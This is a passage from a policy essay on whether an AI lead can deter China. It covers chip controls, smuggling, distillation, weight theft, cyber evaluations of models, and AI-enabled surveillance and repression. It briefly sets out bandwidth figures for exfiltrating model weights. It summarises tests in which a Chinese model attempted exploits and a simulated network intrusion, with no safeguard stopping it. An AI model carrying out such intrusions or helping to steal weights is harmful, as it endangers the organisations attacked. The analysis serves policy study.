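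Smuggling gives China chips that it cannot buy legally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, whose analysis City Journal cites, estimate that smuggled chips supplied about 10% of China's AI training capacity in 2024, and perhaps as much as 40%. According to Anthropic, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The American agency that enforces the controls had 12 export control officers around the world, including two for China and one for all of Southeast Asia.

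At the earlier growth rate, losing 10% of its compute would set China back by about a month, and losing 40% would set it back by about four. Stopping all smuggling would help, but it would not by itself produce the lead Anthropic wants unless the higher estimate is right.

Renting computing power abroad is another way around limits on chip sales. Until recently, American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a company in Beijing could train a model over the internet on chips in another country. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

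A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all foreign computing, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Faisal adds that Z.AI, another Chinese company, may have to delay its planned November model until 2027.

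Suppose Moonshot's releases brought the same improvement as before but came half as often, while American companies kept their pace. Moonshot would then fall six months further behind every year, so a six-month American lead would reach 12 months after one year and 24 months after three. Other forecasts are lower. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind.

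Moonshot's own forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete cut-off. But a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary, so a foreign data centre may not know who its customer is. How well the rule works will depend on how thoroughly Washington makes data centres check who their customers are.

Distillation is harder to block because it uses the same access that companies sell to ordinary customers. Anthropic says Chinese companies create thousands of fraudulent accounts and systematically collect its models' answers. Model providers can close suspicious accounts, share information about them and restrict who may use their best models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that they were doing so more aggressively in November. Providers also lose legitimate customers when they make their checks stricter.

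A developer that mainly copies can get close to the leader but will struggle to pass it. Distillation also takes computing power, so chip controls limit it somewhat. Distillation may explain K3's uneven results, because American companies restrict what their models will do in cybersecurity, which leaves rivals with fewer good examples to copy. *The Decoder* noted that K3's cybersecurity scores fit the allegation by Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's work.

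A thief would gain far more by stealing a model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without its developer's safeguards. American companies don't publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which a thief could send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over six hours. If the developer capped the outgoing connection at 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take 26 days and be much easier to notice.

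Even occasional thefts would undo much of what chip controls achieve. A rival that stole the leader's best model once a year, and made no progress of its own, would be only six months behind on average, though it would still have fewer chips to run the model on. Theft would also become more tempting as the rival lost other ways to catch up.

### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Critics argue that the controls drive Chinese customers to Chinese suppliers. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero (*Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, 2026). Bernstein Research projects that the Chinese-made share of China's AI chips will rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, according to the news site Forkast. Bernstein also expects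 Chinese capacity to exceed demand by 2028.

A rising domestic share of China's chip purchases doesn't necessarily mean that China is making more chips, because the share also rises when imports fall. If China bought 100 chips in one year, including 17 of its own, and imports then dropped from 83 to 14, the domestic share would reach 55% with no increase in Chinese production. Huawei's revenue suggests that production is growing too. But the idea that supply will soon exceed demand is hard to reconcile with McGuire's view that China's shortage will get worse because the need for computing power is growing much faster than Chinese output.

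The critics' best argument is that controls help Huawei learn to make better chips. Epoch AI describes how controls push more AI work onto Huawei's chips, where engineers discover faults that Huawei can then fix. Chinese companies have a strong incentive to help, and several share details of their models openly. This process has not got very far yet. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

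Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be 12–18% of what Nvidia will produce in 2028, even in an optimistic case for China's memory makers. Anthropic says Beijing was spending heavily on self-sufficiency years before the export controls, so it would probably have pursued a domestic industry anyway.

The controls may therefore lengthen the US lead in the 2020s but make China more independent in the 2030s. Whether that is worthwhile depends on when AI becomes decisive. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and on that timeline a Chinese chip industry that matures in 2035 comes too late to matter much. If progress takes decades, the United States will have given up a source of influence over China for a lead that ended before it was most needed.

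Selling chips to preserve that influence would also add to China's computing power. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than any it had allowed before. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. By May, however, Nvidia's chief executive was saying that his company had largely conceded the Chinese market to Huawei, so sales seem unlikely to have come near that number.

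### From a better model to a stronger military

A model in a data centre does not defend anyone until a military, a company or a government agency puts it to use. Suppose one side has a capability L months before its rival and needs D months to field it, while the rival needs D′ months. The leader then fields it first by

L + D′ − D months

Suppose the leader is six months ahead in models but takes 18 months to field the capability, while its rival takes nine. The rival would field it 15 months after the leader's model is ready, three months before the leader.

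| Lead in models (L) | Leader's fielding time (D) | Rival's fielding time (D′) | Leader's advantage in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 9 months | −3 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 9 months | 3 months |
| 24 months | 18 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 9 months | 9 months | 6 months |

These fielding times are invented, but they show how slow fielding can cancel a short lead. In this example, the lead Anthropic hopes for would be long enough, but the lead of late 2026 would not. Halving the leader's fielding time would help as much as adding nine months to its lead in models, and would probably provoke Beijing less than new chip controls.

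Fielding times depend on the capability. Anthropic expects new software for targeting or for finding security flaws to reach the field in weeks. For such software, both D and D′ are small, and the lead in models decides who fields it first. Bauschard's objection about factories and minerals suggests that manufactured weapons take longer, so a lead in models may not decide who fields them first.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base is more than twice as large as America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). He warned that American deterrence will not be credible if America risks running out of critical munitions within weeks. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate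 weaknesses that those controls cannot fix.

Suppose the United States starts making a new AI-guided drone six months before China does. The United States makes 1,000 a month, and China, once it starts, makes 2,000 a month. The United States has 6,000 drones when China starts. Six months later each side has 12,000, and after that China has more. The six-month lead gives the United States more drones for a year, which might deter an attack during that year but not afterward.

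Drones also need only limited intelligence. Anthropic reports that China's military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, although those models are behind the best American ones. Once a model can reliably find a target and avoid jamming, another thousand drones may be worth more than a smarter model. A much better model could still help by designing cheaper drones or running the factories. But China has more factories that could use these improvements, and its government is pushing hard to use AI in robotics.

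China is ahead in energy as well. Chhabra says it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. It also keeps 80–100% more capacity than it needs at peak times, while American grids usually keep about 15% more. This advantage helps little while China lacks the chips to use it, but TIME points out that it could become critical if China got more chips, either through looser American controls or through domestic production. Chips that get past the controls are therefore more dangerous than they would be if China were also short of electricity.

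How quickly the rest of the economy adopts AI also matters. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting near-frontier AI faster than democracies do. American institutions can be slow or divided, and a private company's lead is not automatically available to its government. Segal describes how the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and designated the company a supply chain risk while its model was supporting American operations in Iran.

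But adoption also takes chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A company with few machines can still make an excellent product, but only in small numbers. Export controls are therefore better at limiting how widely China can use AI than at preventing it from training a good model. If China matched the best American model with a fifth of the computing power, it could run only about a fifth as many copies. For work that needs millions of AI agents, such as research or searching all of a country's software for flaws, the lead in chips may last longer than the lead in models and matter more.

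### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Cyber operations offer the best evidence so far about a sudden lead, because software can be deployed without building a factory. After Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that his country was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. For a lead to deter a rival, the rival has to notice it and find it alarming, and at least one specialist in China did.

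In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws, despite the Firefox repairs.

The July test of Kimi K3 gives some idea of how long such a lead lasts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two experiments. In the first, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. In the second, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step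 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5.

Three months after Mythos appeared, the best Chinese model was still well behind in the most dangerous skills. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and Moonshot had published its weights by the end of July. An attacker may not need the best model to break into a poorly protected hospital or water company.

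It is less clear that the lead gave democracies power over China. Anthropic and its partners used it mainly for defence, which could deter attacks by making them less likely to succeed. But repairs to a browser also protect Chinese users, and they close flaws that American intelligence agencies might have wanted to exploit. The head start in defence was also short, because in June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards.

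Using a cyber lead to threaten punishment is harder. A government that proves it can shut down a system also shows its rival what to repair. If it keeps the method secret, the rival has to guess whether the threat is real. The same problem could arise with codes. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said their models had found weaknesses in cryptography. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and believed the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. A state that secretly held such knowledge might learn a great deal about its enemies, but openly threatening them with it would prompt them to change their codes.

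### What would show that a lead deters

If China attacked no one, that would be weak evidence that deterrence had worked, because China may never have intended to attack. Historians face the same problem with the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite the monopoly. It did not invade Western Europe, but historians cannot easily tell whether American bombs deterred it.

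To be deterred by the lead, Beijing would also have to believe in it. Western analysts could test the Chinese models themselves, but in the summer of 2026 their estimates of the lead still ranged from a few weeks to most of a year. Chinese leaders who read only the lowest estimates might not have been deterred by a real lead.

Cybersecurity allows a better test, because attacks are frequent and companies often record them. Researchers could compare organisations that got early access to a model like Mythos with similar ones that got it later. If intruders tried as often as before but succeeded less often, the model would have improved defence without deterring anyone. If state-backed hackers made fewer attempts, that would be evidence of deterrence by denial, provided they had not moved to easier targets.

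The November rule will be a larger test. If it works, the American lead should grow noticeably during 2027. This might discourage China, leading it to cut its spending on frontier models or become readier to accept limits on them. But if China thought it was losing its last chance, it would be more likely to steal models, sabotage data centres or put pressure on Taiwan. Other events will also affect Chinese policy that year, so China's behaviour could not settle the question, but a clear move towards theft, sabotage or pressure on Taiwan would count heavily against relying on a lead.

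The most direct evidence would be Chinese planning documents, or accounts by former officials, showing that leaders had considered an attack and decided against it because they expected American AI to defeat it. Governments usually keep such records secret for decades.

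## Can outside pressure deter repression inside a state?

Repression is the hardest of the three acts to deter. A ruler who stops repressing his own people may lose his office, his freedom or his life, while a government that gives up a bid for dominance abroad loses an opportunity.

Staying in power is about the largest gain a ruler can imagine, and a revolution is about the worst thing he can expect if he eases repression. Foreign governments can seldom make repression fail, because they control neither the police nor the territory. They have to rely on penalties, which still leave the ruler in power. A penalty deters him only if it would hurt more than losing power, even after allowing for the chance that it is never imposed, and few trade sanctions are that painful.

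Outsiders also cannot offer the reassurance that Schelling thought a threat needs. The United States can promise not to attack a state that stops building superintelligence, but it cannot promise a dictator that his people will leave him alone once he stops watching them.

Repression also gives other states little to react to, because it is gradual and usually legal in the country where it happens. For example, a Chinese law on "ethnic unity" that took effect in 2026 makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) describe the law in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* and think only AI could supply enough labour to enforce one so broad. Officials who enforce it are following Chinese law and are not attacking another state.

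Some of the work of repression looks like ordinary quality control. *The party’s AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires developers to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable", and to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. It is hard to see where a foreign government could draw a red line in such a process.

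### What AI has done for the police

The best statistical evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government keep control comes from a study of facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used news reports to count 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with nearly three million government purchasing contracts, including about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

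Unrest led the police to buy more AI. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest that local weather helped to predict, which makes it less likely that something else caused both the unrest and the purchases. The effect was then 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

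The effect of police AI on unrest is harder to measure, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that favoured protest, and found that it produced less unrest where the police already had more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and the same increase in the combination of AI and cameras cut it by half. Cameras without AI had no such effect, nor did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies.

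The study also offers some support for Amodei's argument that AI frees rulers from human enforcers. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. AI was replacing patrol officers, but the police still needed people to analyse its output.

Repression also helped the industry. Within two years of its first police contract from a restive area, a company had produced about ten more software products, many for commercial customers. It became about three times as likely to start exporting.

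Places did not receive the AI at random, so an unmeasured difference between them could explain part of its apparent effect. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their main analysis also excludes contracts issued by provincial governments, which made up almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang.

Much of what outsiders know about Xinjiang comes from leaked documents. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, phones and other sources to pick out people for investigation. In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a classified bulletin about one week in June 2017. That week the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and arrested another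 706.

That system predates modern language models and still relied on people to make the arrests, and enough of them did so for China to intern a very large number of Uyghurs. Amodei is probably right that human enforcers limit repression, but in Xinjiang that limit was weak even without AI replacing them.

Newer systems cover more of the state's work. Ryan and colleagues report that Beijing is pushing courts to use AI to recommend judgments and sentences. It is also paying for models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because commercial models don't monitor those languages well enough. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes proposals from across China to feed camera footage, social media posts and social services reports into AI that predicts incidents. Such proposals, like patents, show what officials want more reliably than whether the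 systems work.

### Where surveillance fails

A ruler who punishes criticism has trouble finding out what people think. Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that this problem also affects AI. Frightened people keep quiet or use coded language, which leaves fewer examples of dissent for a model to learn from.

Yang tested the idea on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a company's model to score their political sensitivity, according to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). He found that AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

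Foreign data only partly fills the gap. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, points out that people on Western platforms don't use the puns and code words that Chinese users have developed to evade censors. Law is an exiled Hong Kong democracy activist with an interest in encouraging dissent, but Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and also found that censorship still depends on people, though they expect that dependence to shrink. Modern language models learn from a much wider range of text than older censorship software, so Yang's results may not apply fully to them.

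Predicting who will cause trouble is harder than deleting posts. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that a government must either punish many harmless people or miss real opponents. Suppose that 100,000 people in a population of a billion would organise a protest. A system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 90,000 organisers and about 10 million other people. Raising the threshold for flagging someone would reduce the total but miss more organisers.

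The main example is the end of China's "zero Covid" policy. Local officials enforced lockdowns so rigidly that protests broke out across the country in November 2022. People held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. On 7 December the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the policy. China's surveillance did not prevent the protests, although police reportedly used phone data to trace some participants afterwards.

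This dilemma constrains only governments that fear a backlash from the people they wrongly punish. Officials in Xinjiang detained people on very weak evidence for years and faced little effective resistance. More capable AI could also investigate each of the 10 million people on the list, so the police would not have to choose between arresting everyone and ignoring the list.

Using AI for repression also presents organisational problems. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China’s Internal Security Apparatus*, call AI "a workaround, not a restructuring", because Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the bureaucracy responsible for it. They warn that AI may create new vulnerabilities. Large stores of personal data are one example. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what appeared to be Shanghai police records on about a billion people.

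The two bodies of evidence are compatible. Facial recognition seems to reduce ordinary local unrest, but a sudden nationwide movement can still surprise the authorities. Reducing local unrest is valuable enough to rulers that they will keep buying the technology.

### Who buys the tools abroad

Other governments are also buying surveillance AI. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,636 international deals for it between 2008 and 2021. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. American exports showed no such pattern.

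The purchases coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, but the cameras may not have caused it. A ruler who is dismantling a democracy may buy surveillance equipment as part of the same effort. The data also cover only announced deals and give equal weight to small and large contracts.

Even so, the figures help show how much influence democracies have. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5 deals each, including 2.2 with China and 0.8 with the United States, so about three-quarters of their deals were with suppliers outside China. Democracies could restrict many of those sales without Beijing's consent, although some buyers would then turn to Chinese companies.

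### The record of sanctions

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department began requiring American suppliers to get a licence before selling to 28 Chinese companies and police bodies, because of repression in Xinjiang. The 28 included the camera maker Hikvision and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. The US government later imposed sanctions on officials in Xinjiang, blocked imports it presumed to involve forced labour and stopped approving new Hikvision equipment for the American market.

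Hikvision's revenue nevertheless rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. iFlytek is now a major supplier of language models to China's police, courts and prisons, according to Ryan and colleagues. Both companies might have grown faster without the restrictions. In late 2024 Hikvision moved to end operations at five subsidiaries in Xinjiang, but the surveillance network there was already in place.

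General research on sanctions looks less bleak at first sight. The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues studied 204 cases in the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They counted a case as a success if the target at least partly complied and the sanctions contributed significantly.

| Aim of the sanctions | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
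| Change of regime or democratisation | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Weakening a military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape had already disputed an earlier edition, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five of the 40, which reduces the success rate from about 35% to 4%. He attributed 18 of the others to the use of force and found no evidence in eight more that the target had conceded. Kimberly Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that Pape gave sanctions no credit when they worked in combination with force.

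Counts of this kind can also understate the value of threats, because a ruler who gives in to a private warning never suffers the sanctions and so may not appear in the data. But sanctions can also make repression worse. Dursun Peksen (2009) found that governments under sanctions between 1981 and 2000 tended to torture, imprison and kill more of their citizens. Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman (2015), however, found that sanctions explicitly aimed at promoting democracy tended to precede improvements in it.

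Even Hufbauer's figures are probably too optimistic for this purpose. Most of the targets were much weaker than the states imposing the sanctions, whereas China is a major trading partner of nearly every democracy and can retaliate. Asking the Communist Party to give up its means of detecting opposition would also not be a modest demand, though asking it to release a prominent prisoner might be.

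### Chips and uncensored news

Denying chips can work without changing the ruler's mind. Anthropic expects frontier AI to make surveillance cheaper, more pervasive and more sophisticated, so a shortage of computing power should limit surveillance. How much this limits repression depends on how much computing power repression needs.

Suppose a government wants to read everything that a billion people say and write, at 20,000 tokens per person per day. A fairly small model, using 30 billion weights for each token, could do it with about 35,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, so this would take about 4% of that output. A model that used 100 times as much computation per token would need 3.5 million H100s, or about four years of production at the 2026 rate.

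This rough estimate leaves out the cost of collecting and transcribing the speech. It suggests that chip controls could not prevent China from scanning its citizens' conversations for signs of dissent. Until domestic chip production catches up, the controls might prevent China from using a highly capable model to monitor every citizen continuously. Such monitoring is closer to what Amodei fears.

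Democracies can also help people get around censorship. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) studied about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them free software for reaching blocked websites. Free access alone had little effect, and nearly half of the recipients never used it. But when the researchers temporarily encouraged students to read foreign news, many kept reading it after the encouragement ended. They learned more about sensitive events and became more critical of the government.

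Such tools are cheap compared with chip controls, but they depend on steady funding. In March 2025 the US government tried to cut off the Open Technology Fund, which supports many of these tools, and restored the money after the fund sued. The tools also do little for people who already know what their government does but are afraid to act. Open support for dissidents can expose them to charges of working for a foreign power, and it confirms the regime's suspicion that outsiders want to overthrow it.

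### A taboo on AI-enabled repression

Amodei wants democracies to prohibit the worst uses of AI at home and then use that precedent to build an international taboo. He argues that mass surveillance or propaganda with powerful AI should sometimes count as a crime against humanity, as should some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons. The domestic precedent is not yet in place. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that many American police departments have used predictive policing.

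The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers persecution and mass imprisonment when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. It does not list surveillance as a crime in itself. China has not joined the court and can veto any UN Security Council resolution referring a case there.

Xinjiang shows how hard it would be to establish the taboo. In August 2022 the UN human rights office found that China's treatment of the Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity. In October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against even holding a debate on the findings.

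A legal standard could still influence people below the ruler. Engineers, company directors and police commanders may want to travel, study abroad or keep money in other countries, and a new government might prosecute them. In 2022 a German court convicted a former Syrian intelligence officer of crimes against humanity while the government he had served was still in power. But a ruler with AI may need fewer people to cooperate, and those who remain would probably be the most loyal.

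The threat of prosecution can also give a ruler more reason to stay in power. Daniel Krcmaric (2018) found that leaders responsible for atrocities became much less likely to go into exile after 1998, when the arrest of Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London showed that exile was no longer safe. In the terms used earlier, prosecution raises the cost of repression, C, but also the expected loss from giving it up, S.

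A taboo against using AI for repression would be easiest to apply to autonomous weapons. Authoritarian surveillance differs only in degree from what many other governments do, while a drone firing on a crowd without a human order is a distinct and often visible event. Banning only this would leave most repression untouched, but it would preserve soldiers' chance to refuse to shoot.

### Balanced abroad and secure at home

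If deterrence between rival blocs succeeded completely, each authoritarian government could use its AI against its own people without fear of invasion. This peace would protect the citizens of democracies, but it would also rule out invasion, which has ended some terrible regimes.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that succession was the main weakness of totalitarian regimes. He noted that ordinary people did not overthrow the major totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, while the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed after their founders died and later leaders relaxed control. Better surveillance, screening for loyalty and longer lives for rulers could reduce this weakness. A world government would also remove the free and richer countries whose example undermines belief in the system. Caplan guessed that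 there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand.

His argument implies that rival blocs would be less stable than a single world state if some blocs remained free. The free blocs would still be visibly prosperous, and officials could defect to them. If every bloc became authoritarian, that influence would disappear.

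Authoritarian rulers have also been more vulnerable to insiders than to popular uprisings. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. AI might be better at preventing coups than uprisings, because a ruler has only a few hundred generals and officials to watch and can collect a lot of information about each. But whoever runs the surveillance system would be well placed to betray the ruler.

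Permanence is a demanding standard. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 34 years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would have to cut the annual risk to about 0.07%. The evidence on facial recognition and censorship does not show a reduction anywhere near that large.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how advanced AI might make totalitarianism permanent. AI systems could preserve a ruler's goals exactly, copy themselves to protect against damage and enforce the same rules after he died, so succession would no longer be a weakness. This would require AI that stays loyal for centuries, which is far beyond what developers can now guarantee. Sceptics of permanent totalitarianism therefore have a strong case about the systems of 2026, but it gets weaker if developers learn to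 control much more capable ones.

### What outsiders can influence

Outside pressure is most likely to deter repression that crosses a border. China's ethnic unity law claims authority over people abroad, including foreigners. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, aligned with the Chinese government, that misused its Claude models. Democracies can arrest agents who threaten exiles, and companies can close the agents' accounts. Beijing may drop some of these operations if they often fail, because its hold on power does not depend on them.

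Poorer governments that import surveillance systems are also easier to influence than China, because many need foreign loans, aid or suppliers. Democracies might do better to offer them help with ordinary policing, on the condition that courts control its use, than to punish them after they have installed Chinese cameras.

Outsiders can probably only slow the most demanding forms of repression in China and make them more expensive. Cost matters to Beijing. One Taiwanese estimate that Law cites put 2019 spending on "stability maintenance" at 1,332 billion yuan, more than the official military budget of 1,190 billion. Chip controls and better tools against censorship could add to that cost, but neither is likely to make leaders give up surveillance they consider essential to their survival.

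The rulers' hold on power will be weakest when a leader dies or the elite splits. Officials then have to decide whether to keep obeying, and credible offers of asylum or amnesty from abroad could affect their choice. Democracies can prepare for such a moment by keeping channels to Chinese officials open and deciding in advance what they would offer, but they cannot create one by threatening Beijing.

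## What deterrence would ask of democracies at home

To use AI to deter a rival, democratic governments would have to make threats and promises that the rival believes. They would need some control over the companies that build AI models, and voters willing to live near data centres. They would also have to keep their own leaders from using the same tools against the public. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, because the strongest AI companies are American.

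### Whether rivals would believe the threats

In 1994 James Fearon, who now argues that nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, gave a reason to think that democracies make especially believable threats. A leader who publicly threatens a foreign state and then backs down may look weak or foolish to voters, who can remove him. Fearon called this penalty an audience cost. Suppose a president would lose 20 by letting a rival have its way and 50 by fighting. A private threat would be a bluff, because he would lose less by giving in. If he made the threat in public and backing down would lose him another 40 at home, he would lose 60 by giving in and would rather fight. A rival that understands this has reason to take the public threat seriously.

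Later tests gave mixed results. In a 2007 survey experiment by Michael Tomz, some Americans read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others about one who threatened to intervene and then didn't. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher for the empty threat. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) found that leaders in real crises usually avoid threats clear enough to trap them, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) showed that much of the earlier statistical evidence came from disputes in which nobody had made an explicit threat. When they looked only at explicit threats, democracies were no more successful than other states.

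These findings don't completely refute Fearon, since leaders who fear audience costs will avoid making empty threats. But autocrats can face audience costs too. Jessica Weeks (2008) found that autocracies whose elites can punish the leader signal their resolve about as well as democracies do.

Audience costs, the support leaders lose when they back down from a public threat, would probably add little to the credibility of a threat to disable an AI project. Voters could not see a rival's AI starting to design its successors the way they can see an invasion. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that a president who justifies a retreat by citing new information loses much less support. Evidence about a rival's AI would be secret and ambiguous, so a president could nearly always use that excuse. Democracies would do better to rely on denial, which depends less on what a president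 decides at the last moment.

### Promises that outlast an election

A rival that complies needs to know that the next president will also hold back. The American record on AI is not reassuring. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. He had also left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, three years after President Obama made it, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying.

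If a policy has an 80% chance of surviving each presidential election, it has about a 51% chance of surviving three and a 33% chance of surviving five. A coalition that had to contain China for 20 years would therefore need much more durable policies.

Democracies can keep their commitments when governments change. A 2009 study by Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues found that a new leader with different supporters is more likely to break alliance commitments in a non-democracy than in a democracy. American export controls on advanced chips have also survived a change of party, though policy can change within a single presidency. The Trump administration blocked sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July.

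Laws last longer than executive orders. Amodei supports two bills in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step towards tighter chip controls. A law that promised to relax the controls if China accepted inspections would probably be much harder to pass, and a treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress may therefore make American pressure on China permanent while American promises depend on who is president. That would keep S high in the earlier inequality, because Beijing could not count on any reward for holding back.

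### Authority over private companies

A government cannot credibly promise that its country will slow down if its companies are free to ignore the promise. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). The accord's controls are voluntary, as CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

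The accord had four commitments but no dates. In December, the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) accepted some dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | End of 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of 2026 |
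| Publish a plan and schedule for technical safeguards | End of 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal standards for those safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor in December and release a model in January that the auditor has not examined. The accord is also voluntary, so it gives officials no legal power to fine a company or stop a release. Amazon and Microsoft have not signed it.

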